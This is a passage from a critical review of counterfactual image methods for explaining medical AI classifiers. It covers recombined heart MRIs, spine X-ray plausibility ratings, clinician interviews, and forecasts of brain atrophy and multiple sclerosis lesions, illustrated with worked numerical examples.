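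The user then picks a target scan to explain and one or more source scans that the classifier has given the opposite label. The user can filter the sources by age and other details, so that a 65-year-old's scan receives parts only from people of similar age. The user also chooses which of the three structures to replace. The program deletes them from the target, lines up the centre of each source structure with the centre of the gap, and copies pixels outwards from there. It repeats this for every frame of the film and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

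If the classifier's answer changes, the recombined scan is a counterfactual. Guo and colleagues attribute the change to the replaced structure because nothing else in the scan changed. The method cannot produce speckle because it doesn't follow the classifier's gradient or adjust single pixels.

### Which parts changed the classifier's answer

Guo and colleagues took 100 scans, 21 of which the classifier had labelled as hypertension and 79 as normal. They paired every scan in one group with every scan in the other, in both directions, which gave 3,318 pairings. Each pairing had seven possible combinations of structures, so this made 23,226 recombined scans.

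| Structures replaced | Answers changed (of 3,318) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle cavity | 520 | 15.7% |
| Left ventricle muscle | 0 | 0% |
| Right ventricle cavity | 496 | 14.9% |
| Left cavity and muscle | 639 | 19.3% |
| Muscle and right cavity | 762 | 23.0% |
| Both cavities | 471 | 14.2% |
| All three | 782 | 23.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that replacing more structures changes more of the classifier's answers, and that the classifier has correctly linked features of the heart to hypertension. The table only partly supports this, since replacing both cavities changed fewer answers than replacing the left one alone.

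Replacing all three structures left the classifier's answer unchanged in 76% of pairings, even though the new chambers came from someone with the opposite label. Much of what the classifier uses may therefore lie outside the chambers. The cardiologist raised this possibility when he saw one of the examples, saying "one would hope that you're not looking at abdominal fat". He reasoned that if the classifier did rely on fat, it would hardly matter which part of a heart one pasted in.

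The percentages are also shares of pairings, not patients. Each of the 21 people labelled as having hypertension received parts from 79 others. If three of them were borderline cases whose label changed with every swap, they would account for 237 changed answers, or 7% of a row.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the pasted chamber comes from a patient with the *same* label. That swap should rarely change the answer. If it changed the answer about as often as a chamber from the opposite group does, the cause would be the pasting rather than the chamber. Sobieski and colleagues ran a comparable check on lung CT by replacing random pieces of healthy lung.

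The strangest result is the zero for swapping the left ventricle's muscle alone, because the muscle's thickness is one of the first things doctors look at in severe hypertension. The classifier does seem to respond to the muscle in combination with other parts, since swapping it along with the right cavity changed 23.0% of answers, compared with 14.9% for the right cavity alone. Guo and colleagues warn against treating the zero as a medical finding and suspect a flaw in the method.

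The reason none of the 3,318 answers changed may be technical. In cross-section, the heart muscle forms a ring around the cavity, so the ring's centre lies in the cavity. If the program starts copying from there, it may transfer no muscle at all. Counting the pixels that differ between the original and recombined scans would settle this.

### "That's not what a real person looks like"

Guo and colleagues showed the method to two people they call medical experts. One, the only practising doctor, is a paediatric cardiologist with nine years of experience who examines heart MRIs and uses AI daily to outline the chambers. The other is a data scientist who spent eight years on brain imaging and had recently moved to heart imaging. Both attended three online meetings of about an hour each, saw the whole procedure demonstrated on the hypertension classifier, and received a set of recombined scans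 to examine. They did not have to decide whether any of the classifier's answers was correct.

Both liked the general approach. The data scientist found it less technically demanding than heat maps, which he thought required some knowledge of how the network is built. He also thought it was useful to keep the swaps that did not change the answer, because they help show which structures matter. The cardiologist wanted to try combinations such as a small left ventricle with an enlarged right one, or a thick left ventricle with a normal right one. He thought these would make more physiological sense than moving a whole heart from one person into another.

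They disagreed about filtering by age and other patient details. The data scientist thought it might be unnecessary if the classifier had never received those details. The cardiologist considered it essential, because otherwise the classifier might be responding to differences between patients that have nothing to do with the heart. The cardiologist has the better argument, because a network can estimate a person's age from an image alone, as the tests of X-ray editors showed. Leaving age out of the inputs therefore doesn't stop a classifier from using it.

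The cardiologist objected mainly to the recombined hearts. He said that one can manipulate the image, but "that's not what a real person looks like". He explained that the muscle and cavity of the left ventricle depend on each other because the muscle encloses the cavity.

Pasting heart muscle from one patient's image into another's can change more than the thickness of the wall. Suppose the target's left ventricle has a cavity with a radius of 25 mm and a wall 8 mm thick, so its muscle lies 25 to 33 mm from the centre. The source has a smaller cavity, with a radius of 20 mm, and a thickened wall of 12 mm, so its muscle lies 20 to 32 mm from the centre. Pasting the source's muscle into the target covers the outer 5 mm of the target's blood and leaves a 1 mm gap outside the new wall. Pasting the target's muscle into the source leaves an empty 5 mm gap between the blood and the muscle.

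Even chambers that fit together may not work together. Blood flows in a single loop, so the two ventricles of a healthy heart have to pump almost the same amount over time. A recombined heart could have a left ventricle that pumps 90 ml per beat and a right ventricle that pumps 60 ml. Each volume can be normal for the patient it came from, but a person with both ventricles would run short of blood in the lungs within a minute.

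These faults are anatomical and unrelated to noise. Each part has the texture of a real scan because it was cut from one. A filter that removes speckle, like the one Jeanneret and colleagues used, is not designed to find a right ventricle of the wrong size. The change is also spatially coherent in a limited sense, since the altered pixels form connected regions with the shape of a real structure, but that structure has the wrong relationship to its neighbours.

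Before consulting the experts, Guo and colleagues ran the outlining software on a random set of recombined scans, and it found the three structures where they should be. The cardiologist later noticed a flaw that this check had missed, a double wall in the right ventricle of a recombined heart. He said it might not affect the outlining but would probably affect any analysis of the whole image.

The hypertension classifier does analyse the whole image, so this remark also undermines the explanation. Guo and colleagues attribute any change in its answer to the replaced structure, but replacing a structure can create a double wall or a gap, and the classifier may be responding to that. An implausible image can therefore be misleading about the classifier as well as the patient.

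Before the interviews, Guo and colleagues used earlier research to define a good counterfactual as one that changes as little as possible, is plausible and means something to its reader. They expected parts from real patients to guarantee plausibility. After the interviews, they concluded that their definition of a plausible image differed from what experts expect. To make the parts fit, the program would have to alter the tissue around them, which conflicts with the aim of changing little. They suggest that a GAN could fill the gap, but a generator would bring back the doubt about whether a change comes from it or from the classifier.

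The data scientist thought the method would suit organs with clearly separate structures, such as the heart and the skeleton, but not the folds of the brain. The cardiologist wanted a person to judge in each case whether the method was suitable.

### A plausibility scale for the spine

A doctor's objection is easier to act on if it identifies what is wrong with the image. In *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis*, Kaveevorayan, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) drew up a rating scale that separates several kinds of fault. They worked with 1,613 spinal X-rays from one hospital in Thailand. Their diffusion model changes a measurement of the spine and redraws the X-ray to match.

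One such measurement is the slip ratio, which shows how far a vertebra has moved out of line with its neighbour:

slip ratio = |xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁| / wᵢ

Here xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁ are the horizontal positions of the two vertebrae, and wᵢ is the width of the vertebra. A vertebra 40 mm wide that has moved by 10 mm has a slip ratio of 0.25. The model can also change disc height and the spacing of the sacroiliac joints, which connect the spine to the pelvis.

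As the slip ratio rose in the altered X-rays, a classifier gave a higher probability of spondylolisthesis, the condition in which a vertebra slips. Kaveevorayan and colleagues had trained the classifier with a penalty for breaking this rule, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked, although they treat it as an audit of the classifier.

Two radiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, independently rated the altered X-rays on four dimensions, from 1 (implausible) to 5 (highly plausible). They compared the images with real X-rays of similar disease.

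| Dimension | What the radiologists judged |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | Whether the shape of the vertebrae, the spacing of the joints and the density of the bone look natural |
| Pathology | Whether the signs of disease fit its known course, for example a disc that gradually narrows |
| Image quality | Whether contrast, edges and noise match those of clinical X-rays |
| Geometry | Whether the edited measurement shows in the image without putting the spine in an impossible position |

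On this scale, a recombined heart would probably score well for image quality but badly for anatomy or geometry. The pathology dimension comes closest to measuring whether a change resembles disease progression.

The average scores were high for all four kinds of edit: 4.6 for a slipped vertebra, 4.5 for extreme curvature, 4.4 for a severely collapsed disc and 4.3 for fusion of one sacroiliac joint. The scores appear to come from only 30 altered X-rays, seven or eight of each kind.

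The radiologists' agreement was good for such a subjective judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. If both gave mostly 4s and 5s, they might agree on half the ratings by chance, and a kappa of 0.78 would then mean that they agreed on 89% in total.

The published scores are broken down by type of edit, not by dimension. An image counted as clinically plausible if its mean score from both radiologists was at least 4.0. If that mean covers the four dimensions, an X-ray with 5 for anatomy, pathology and image quality but 1 for geometry would pass, even though the spine it shows could not exist. Requiring a minimum score on every dimension would prevent this.

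Kaveevorayan and colleagues also report no ratings of real X-rays on the same scale, so the scores have no baseline. The mammogram study showed why a baseline matters. The spine radiologists also judged whether each image could show a real patient from everyday practice. However detailed the scale, this judgment concerns realism, because it leaves out the particular patient whose X-ray the model altered.

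Another check tests more directly for the kind of fault seen in the recombined hearts. In real X-rays, vertebrae that have slipped further tend to have thinner discs next to them, with a correlation of −0.78. The correlation in the altered images is −0.76, so the model seems to have kept this relationship. The system took these measurements itself, so its errors on altered images could go unnoticed. For hearts, a similar check would compare how much blood the left and right ventricles pump.

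### What clinicians say when researchers ask them

High plausibility scores show that clinicians accept an image, but not that they need it to be plausible. Researchers chose what to ask when they wrote the spine scale, and so did Min and colleagues when they asked their radiologists about natural disease progression. Eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal photographs from real ones, but this shows only that the photographs look real. Any claim that clinicians want realistic changes is an inference from such results.

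There is little direct evidence of what clinicians say about altered images in their own words. It includes the objection from a single cardiologist and the written comments of the radiology residents who watched the chest X-ray videos. The radiologists in the spine study thought the altered X-rays could be useful for teaching, because junior doctors seldom see such rare cases. When 15 radiologists and residents tried the whole system, they asked for practical features, such as uploading many images at once and a connection to the hospital's image archive.

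More clinicians have commented on explanations of AI systems that work with patient records. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, radiology, surgery and cancer care. Each saw the same simple example explained with scores for the importance of each input, with a counterfactual, and with a set of rules.

The clinicians tended to prefer the importance scores, which they could understand at a glance, although some found them too simple to believe. Counterfactuals took longer to understand but offered more insight. In the interviews, clinicians raised two objections that also apply to counterfactual images. First, a change that alters the model's prediction may not cause a change in the patient's health. Second, a counterfactual draws attention away from the patient to someone else, with no clear reason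 to choose that person over countless others.

This second objection is literally true of a recombined heart MRI, because part of the image belongs to another patient. Methods that keep the patient's identity, such as the eye-image editors that Posada and colleagues tested, might answer it. But Röber and colleagues did not show their clinicians any altered scans, so we don't know whether these methods would satisfy them. They recruited through personal contacts, so people already interested in AI are probably overrepresented, and the interviews lasted only half an hour.

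A larger study used counterfactuals that work much like the recombined hearts. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. To explain a high-risk prediction, a program searches the records of 100 other admissions and replaces the fewest of the patient's measurements with values from them needed to bring the predicted risk below a threshold. In one example, it replaced the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply.

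Such a record may have the same fault as a recombined heart. Heart rate and blood pressure affect each other, so one person's heart rate may not fit another's blood pressure. An expert clinician checked that the five invented patients in the survey were realistic, and the counterfactual versions would need the same check. The survey measured clinicians' trust in the model, their understanding of the model and the explanation, and whether the explanation changed which measurements they considered important. It did not measure whether they would mind an impossible patient.

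All three types of explanation in the survey had positive effects, but importance scores had the strongest effect on every measure. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types together. Of the 62 people who began the survey, 23 did not finish it, so the results reflect the views of those willing to complete it.

Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Chew with data in tables, in which counterfactuals did better than heat maps of important inputs and made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. If the same held for images, counterfactuals might help doctors more than other kinds of explanation, even if doctors prefer those.

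Clinicians also use "plausible" to describe a believable reason for an alert, rather than a believable picture. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of tools that warn hospital staff about patients, four participants wanted plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their own view. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink the decision. Seven participants wanted explanations that fit the way they already think. That is harder to reconcile with finding a classifier's mistakes, because an explanation that always fits a doctor's expectations could not have revealed that a skin cancer classifier responds to pink light.

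Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about how a system works than about what to do with its output, whereas the AI experts stressed technical details and performance measures. This suggests that a doctor looking at a counterfactual image may want to know whether to order a biopsy or ignore the prediction, and that a realistic image is useful only if it helps with that decision. This is also an inference, because the study concerned decision support in general.

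No clinician in these findings asked for images that show a disease progressing or a treatment working. The closest was the cardiologist's wish for combinations of chambers that make physiological sense. *Clinicians' Voice* also reports a clinician's comment that counterfactuals might be used for prognosis, but it came with the warning about causality.

Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients ("patient proxies") judged AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. The report's summary mentions scenarios but not scans, so the result is not evidence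 that patients want to see altered images of their own bodies.

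## Brain scans and follow-up X-rays: does the change match real progression or treatment?

The Dutch clinicians' warning about cause and effect applies to pictures of how a disease will progress, because a single altered scan can seem to answer three questions. It can seem to show what would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer, how the patient will look in a few years, and how the patient would look under another treatment, though the correct image may be different for each.

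### One shrinking hippocampus

The hippocampus is a small structure on each side of the brain that people need to form memories. It shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and more slowly in ordinary ageing. In an invented example, a patient's hippocampus measures 3,500 cubic millimetres, and a classifier labels anything below 3,200 as Alzheimer's disease, though a real classifier would use the whole scan. The nearest counterfactual image shows the same brain with a hippocampus just over 300 cubic millimetres smaller.

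If the hippocampus loses a fixed share of its volume each year, the time it takes to get there is

years = ln(3,200 / 3,500) ÷ ln(1 − yearly loss)

At a hypothetical rate of 4% a year from disease, the patient would reach 3,200 after 2.2 years, compared with 8.9 years at 1% a year from ageing. The altered image is identical in both cases, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether it shows approaching illness or normal ageing.

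The image also gives no information about treatment. If a drug halved the loss from disease to 2% a year, the patient would have 3,294 cubic millimetres left after three years with the drug and 3,097 without it. These two volumes are on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and the counterfactual at 3,200 matches neither.

Measured rates of brain atrophy differ from one another by almost as much as those in generated images. *Rostral associations of MRI atrophy of the amygdala and entorhinal cortex* gives yearly rates for people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that scans the same volunteers repeatedly. *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease* gives higher rates for both patients and healthy people.

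| Group | Loss per year | Years from 3,500 to 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, higher figure | 4.66% | 1.9 |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | 3.23% | 2.7 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI | 1.65% | 5.4 |
| Healthy, higher figure | 1.41% | 6.3 |
| Healthy, ADNI | 0.83% | 10.8 |

These are averages, and individuals vary widely. *Changes in hippocampal volume during a preceding 10-year period* followed men whose memory and thinking remained normal, and they lost between 0.9% and 20% of the hippocampus in a decade. The 300 cubic millimetres in the example are 8.6%, well within that range. The distinction is even harder to make in older people. According to *Rates of Decline in Alzheimer Disease Decrease with Age*, older patients lose tissue more slowly than younger ones, while the rate in healthy people stays level or rises with age, so the two rates converge.

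Drawing the rest of the brain correctly would make the image more realistic, but a doctor would still need to know how long the change took. In ADNI, the amygdala, which lies next to the hippocampus, shrinks about twice as fast as the hippocampus in both patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. By the time the hippocampus had lost 300 cubic millimetres, the amygdala would have lost about 18% of its volume in a typical patient and 17% in a typical healthy person.

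Many altered images don't represent a specific amount of elapsed time. In *Controllable Counterfactual Generation for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Liu, Wang and colleagues turned ADNI scans of healthy people into scans with Alzheimer's disease by changing the class label given to a diffusion model. The fluid-filled ventricles grew and the hippocampus shrank, as doctors would expect. But the model learned only from each person's first scan, so its images don't show change over any particular number of years.

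A smooth series of images can be more misleading, because it looks like a film of one patient getting worse. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) finds the direction in a generator's latent space that separates healthy from diseased images, then moves a patient's latent code along it. The resulting images pass through the grades of spinal fractures or diabetic retinopathy, although the training labels only distinguished healthy from diseased. The series orders images by severity, but a real patient may not pass through every stage, since a vertebra can collapse in a single fall.

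*Counterfactual Image Synthesis for Discovery of Personalized Predictive Image Markers* (2022) examines how the current scan of a patient with multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord, would have to differ for the predicted course of the disease to change. These differences could reveal early warning signs, especially in patients with few lesions who unexpectedly develop more. But removing such a sign from the patient might not prevent the disease from progressing.

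### Later X-rays of the same patient

Researchers can test a generator with longitudinal data, meaning scans of the same patient taken at different times. They give it the earlier scan, have it generate the later one, and compare the result with the actual later scan.

Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Counterfactual Generation via Multimodal Autoregression*, built a dataset for this purpose, ICG-CXR, from two public collections of chest X-rays and reports. It contains 11,439 sets from 7,388 patients. Each set has an earlier X-ray, a later one taken within 100 days, a prompt describing how the disease changed, and a longer text interpreting the visible differences. The short interval reduces unrelated changes. GPT-4 wrote both texts by comparing the radiologists' reports on the two X-rays, without using the images.

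Their editor, ProgEmu, treats each set as one sequence, with the earlier X-ray and the prompt first, followed by the later X-ray and the interpretation. It converts an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, which serve as its words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. When a user supplies an X-ray and a prompt, ProgEmu generates the later X-ray and the interpretation.

In one example, the prompt described slightly less fluid around the right lung and unchanged masses. The lower corner of the lung was sharper in both the real follow-up X-ray and ProgEmu's generated image. ProgEmu also kept the masses visible, whereas the other editors blurred or removed them.

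Ma and colleagues compared the editors on 760 sets from patients who were not in the training data. They ran a classifier on each generated X-ray and compared its findings with those in the report on the real later X-ray. The last two columns of the table show how well the findings agreed. F1 combines the share of flagged findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the classifier flags.

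| Editor | FID (lower is better) | Area under the curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 37.60 | 0.774 | 0.889 |
| BiomedJourney | 36.62 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| CXR-IRGen | 35.39 | 0.524 | 0.761 |
| ProgEmu | 29.21 | 0.792 | 0.891 |

ProgEmu's images were the most realistic by FID, but BiomedJourney had a higher area under the curve. When a peer reviewer raised this, Ma and colleagues called the difference marginal. The difference is about 0.05, while ProgEmu's lead over PIE on F1 is only 0.002. Reviewers also objected that no medical professionals had assessed the results and that the test included no X-rays from an independent source. Ma and colleagues left both to future work.

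ProgEmu receives a description of the outcome before drawing it, because GPT-4 wrote the prompt from the report on the later X-ray. The labels used for scoring come from that same report. A good score therefore shows that the editor can draw a described change in this patient's chest, but not that anyone could have predicted the change. The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, an unaltered copy of the earlier X-ray, which might score well because many findings persist from one X-ray to the next, as the masses did in the example.

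The written interpretation comes after the image in the sequence and describes differences that are already there. Ma and colleagues say it provides a causal chain for validating the image, but it cannot explain why fluid around a lung decreased, which could be because a doctor drained it or because the patient recovered. Generating the image and text together also brought no clear benefit, since a version with two separate networks scored higher on two of the three text measures and slightly higher on the area under the curve.

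### Forecasting a brain

Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì (2025), in *Brain Latent Progression*, present BrLP, which takes a brain MRI and a target age and forecasts the scan at that age without a description of the outcome. They used 11,730 scans from 2,805 people in three long-term studies and kept 15% of the people for testing. The first and last visits were about four years apart on average. They also tested BrLP on 962 people from a fourth study.

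BrLP first compresses a brain scan from about 2.2 million voxels to 15,360 numbers. A diffusion model learns to generate these compressed scans from a person's age, sex, cognitive status (normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease) and the volumes of five brain regions. A second network, trained on pairs of scans of the same person at two ages, adds the patient's own scan as an input.

BrLP first uses a much simpler model to estimate the five volumes at the target age. This model is a regression if the patient has only one scan, or a disease-progression model fitted to the patient's earlier volumes if there are several. The diffusion model then generates a brain to match the estimated volumes. Because each run starts from different random noise, BrLP runs the diffusion model 64 times and averages the compressed results before turning them back into a scan. Averaging smooths out irregular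 jumps between successive ages, and the spread of the 64 results gives a measure of uncertainty. The spread was larger for forecasts further ahead, and forecasts with more spread were less accurate.

The table shows how closely BrLP's predictions matched the actual follow-up scans when the model was given one earlier scan. Volume errors are percentages of total brain volume.

| Cognitive status | Structural similarity | Hippocampus error | Ventricle error |
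|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.916 | 0.017 | 0.175 |
| Mild impairment | 0.915 | 0.019 | 0.225 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.910 | 0.031 | 0.364 |

Across all participants, the hippocampus error was 0.022% of brain volume, compared with 0.030% for two earlier methods. In a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, that is about 260 cubic millimetres. If the figure covers both hippocampi, each is off by about 130, roughly what the patient in the worked example loses in a year at 4%. For people with Alzheimer's disease, the same calculation gives an error equal to about 16 months of loss. Forecasts of the hippocampus can therefore be informative over several years, but a forecast for next year would be mostly error.

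Puglisi and colleagues think the errors are larger in Alzheimer's disease because BrLP underestimates how fast the disease progresses. An older method, CounterSynth, did better on the hippocampus in these patients (0.024%), apparently because it exaggerates ageing in everyone and so comes closer to the real change in people whose brains are shrinking quickly.

BrLP also had an advantage over a doctor, because it received each person's final cognitive status. For someone who developed Alzheimer's disease between the scans, the forecast used a diagnosis that nobody had made at the time of the first scan.

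They tested how much the status matters by labelling patients with Alzheimer's disease as normal. With one earlier scan, this had a small effect, raising the hippocampus error from 0.031% to 0.035%. The structural similarity, measured across the whole image, was 0.907 with either label. With several earlier scans, the increase in the hippocampus error was not statistically significant, probably because the patient's own history already showed how fast the hippocampus was shrinking.

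Trials of Alzheimer's drugs need patients who will get worse quickly, because a drug's effect is hard to see in people who barely change. Puglisi and colleagues used BrLP to pick the people whose hippocampus would shrink most in two years. It found 20.5% more of them than random selection did, but a plain regression found 25.7% more without generating any images. In the independent study, BrLP found 15.3% more and the regression 18.8% more.

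BrLP and the regression each lost about a quarter of their advantage on the new data, although Puglisi and colleagues take BrLP's smaller drop in percentage points as a sign that it generalises better. For the hippocampus, the regression's predicted volume is the better forecast. This is unsurprising, because BrLP draws a hippocampus to match a volume that a regression supplies, and drawing it can only add error. BrLP's image may still show where the brain is losing tissue.

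### The trouble with copying the first scan

A structural similarity above 0.9 does not show that a model has predicted disease progression, because most of a brain hardly changes in a few years. At BrLP's resolution, the 300 cubic millimetres in the worked example fill only about 90 of the 2.2 million voxels. A program that returned the first scan unchanged would match nearly all of the later scan but miss the progression.

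A model trained to reproduce the whole future scan can reduce its error most easily by copying the present one, a failure that Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) call identity collapse in *Progression as Latent Drift*. They traced which voxels drove the training and found the signal spread over the whole image, including the skull. When the model predicted only the difference between the two scans, the signal concentrated around regions that really changed, such as the hippocampus.

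Their method compresses both scans into lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂, and predicts the difference after rounding it:

change = s × round( (z₂ − z₁) / s )

Rounding sets any difference smaller than half a step s to zero. This removes the faint differences that scanner noise leaves throughout the brain, which a network would otherwise learn to imitate. It only works if real changes are larger than the noise. The earliest changes of a disease are the smallest, so the rounding could erase them too.

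Feng and colleagues measured similarity in two ways on 1,140 pairs of scans, once for the whole image and once for the change alone.

| Method | Similarity of the whole scan | Similarity of the change |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.961 | 0.771 |
| BrLP | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.948 | 0.820 |

CycleGAN scores best on the whole scan and worst on the change, as one would expect from a model that mostly copies its input. The differences in the second column are small, but the new method also predicted the size of the change well, at 0.93 to 1.18 times the real change in the hippocampus, cerebellum and ventricles. This ratio is easier to interpret than a similarity score because a copy would score 0.

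The researchers also ran an Alzheimer's classifier on the forecast scans. Its results matched the patients' real diagnoses at that time for 88.3% of the new method's scans and 82.8% of BrLP's. This is weaker evidence of forecasting ability, because the test included people who already had the disease at the first scan. For them, an unchanged copy of that scan would often give the right diagnosis.

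Other developers also report improvements on BrLP. *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling* (2026) found that BrLP got the ventricles and the thalamus right on average but distorted the overall shape of the brain. The paper's own model had errors two to three times lower on scans from an independent source. *Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, predicting from a single earlier scan, had a hippocampus error 7.7% lower than BrLP's and a ventricle error 28.5% lower. Structural similarity improved by only 0.9%, another sign that this score reveals little about the disease.

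### Three steps to a patient who does not exist

Researchers can check a forecast against the patient's next scan. No such scan exists for an image of the patient under a treatment the patient never received, so that image depends on assumptions about what causes what. A structural causal model expresses these assumptions as equations.

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, developed a general way to use neural networks for the equations in a causal model and tested it on brain MRI. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes a model of this kind, in which age and sex affect the volumes of the brain and ventricles, which in turn affect the scan. When the researchers set a 49-year-old's age to 80, the ventricles grew and the brain shrank.

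The three steps (abduction, action and prediction) are easiest to follow with one number instead of a scan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the volume of a hippocampus after three years is

volume = 3,500 − 420 × (1 − 0.5 × T) + u

T is 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 if not, so the drug halves the average loss of 420. The hidden factor u stands for everything else about the patient. This patient did not take the drug, and the scan after three years shows 3,150.

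Abduction finds the hidden factor, u. Without u, the equation gives 3,080, so u must be 70. Action sets T to 1. Prediction recalculates the volume with the same u, which gives 3,500 − 210 + 70 = 3,360. According to the model, this patient would have kept 210 cubic millimetres more by taking the drug.

That answer depends on how the hidden factor enters the equation. Perhaps the disease simply runs more slowly in this patient, so that the hidden factor multiplies the loss:

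volume = 3,500 − 420 × (1 − 0.5 × T) × k

The patient lost 350 instead of 420, so k is 0.83. With the drug, the loss would have been 175 and the volume 3,325, so the drug would have saved 175 instead of 210. Both equations reproduce the real scan exactly. If u averages 0 and k averages 1 across patients, both also predict the same average volume with the drug and the same average without it, so even a very large trial that compared averages could not show which equation is right.

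A whole scan has thousands of hidden factors. *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that the reversible networks that Pawlowski's approach needs are impractical for 3D brain scans. It therefore compresses the scan and uses simpler statistical equations for the first two steps. *Causal Image Synthesis of Brain MR in 3D* (2023) instead combines the causal equations with a GAN.

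Researchers usually judge such models by whether a classifier or a doctor recognises the intended change. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), for instance, measures effectiveness for brain scans and chest X-rays. In *Counterfactual medical images generation for lung disease diagnosis using probabilistic causal models* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that medical experts confirmed the intended lung condition in 93.27% of their altered images. As with the altered retinas, these results don't show that a particular patient's disease would have looked like the altered image.

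Follow-up scans can be used to check counterfactual images of ageing, and some of the people in BrLP's data returned for scans up to 16 years after their first. They can't validate an image of a path that the patient did not take. *Synthesizing Individualized Aging Brains in Health and Disease with Generative Models* (2025), for example, simulates the same person's brain with healthy ageing and with disease, and a follow-up scan can confirm at most one of the two. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* argues that nobody can validate counterfactual images because no ground truth exists for them, which is too broad a claim where the change is ageing.

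### What a randomised trial can show

Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis*, state the problem formally. Let Yᵢ(t) be the number of new or enlarged brain lesions that patient i would have on treatment t, and Yᵢ(0) the number on a placebo. The effect of the treatment on this patient is

Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(0)

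A patient takes either the treatment or the placebo, so the outcome under the other is always missing. Switching treatments later doesn't recover it, because by then the patient is older and the disease has progressed.

A randomised trial makes it possible to estimate an average instead. Chance decides who gets the drug, so patients with similar scans should differ only by the treatment. For patients with features x, the average effect is

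τ(x) = average Y among treated patients with x − average Y among placebo patients with x

Durso-Finley and colleagues trained a network to predict how many lesions a patient would have on a placebo or each of four drugs, using MRI scans taken before treatment, age, sex and a disability score. The data came from 1,817 patients in four trials. One part of the network processes every patient's scan, and five separate branches each predict the lesion count for one option. Each patient's data trains only the branch for the treatment they received, but for a new patient all five branches make a prediction, so the output is five lesion counts rather than an image.

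The researchers could not check the predicted effect for any individual, so they checked groups. For each drug, they sorted patients into thirds by the benefit the network predicted. Within each third, they compared the real lesion counts of people who had taken the drug with those of people who had taken the placebo. The third with the largest predicted benefit had a significantly larger real reduction than the patients as a whole, and the third with the smallest predicted benefit had a smaller one. The network had therefore learned something about who responds, but the average for each third does not show whether the drug helped everyone in it.

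In a second check, after an adjustment for the greater risks of stronger drugs, patients who happened to receive the treatment that the network would have recommended did better on average than those who received something else.

Pooling trials weakens the argument from randomisation. Two of the four trials compared the strong drug ocrelizumab with an interferon and had no placebo group. To estimate ocrelizumab's effect against placebo, the network has to use placebo patients from other trials, and patients were not randomised between those two groups. The trials recruited similar patients, which helps, but the comparison still assumes that the groups are alike. The researchers also left out patients who missed scans, and people may drop out for reasons related to their treatment.

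Favero, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks*, made this kind of prediction as an image, using scans of 2,131 patients from the same trials. Their diffusion model uses a patient's scans and treatment to generate a map of where new or enlarged lesions will appear in the second year. Lesions can form in many places, so a forecast can be reasonable even if it puts a lesion in the wrong spot. The researchers therefore generate many maps and combine them, for instance into a heat map from 100 samples.

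They first tested the maps for treatments that patients had actually received. Balanced accuracy for predicting whether new lesions would appear in the white matter was 68%, compared with 50% for a guess based on how common such lesions are. For predicting whether a patient would have any new lesion, the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 for Avonex, a weaker drug, to 0.87 for ocrelizumab. The ocrelizumab figure may depend on a single patient with a lesion, because the test set probably contained about 57 patients on the drug, and only 1.5% of ocrelizumab patients in the training set had new lesions in the second year.

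To make the counterfactual maps, the researchers retrained the model on scans from before treatment, because a scan taken after a year already shows the effect of whatever the patient took. They then generated future maps for one patient under several drugs, and the maps for stronger drugs showed fewer lesions.

The model would produce the same trend even if it ignored the patient's scan, because it learned from patients who averaged 3.33 new lesions in the second year on placebo and 0.07 on ocrelizumab. Favero and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of treatment effects to future work. To show that the maps reflect the individual patient, they could sort patients by the difference between their placebo and drug maps, then compare real outcomes within each group, as Durso-Finley and colleagues did.

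### When doctors choose the treatment

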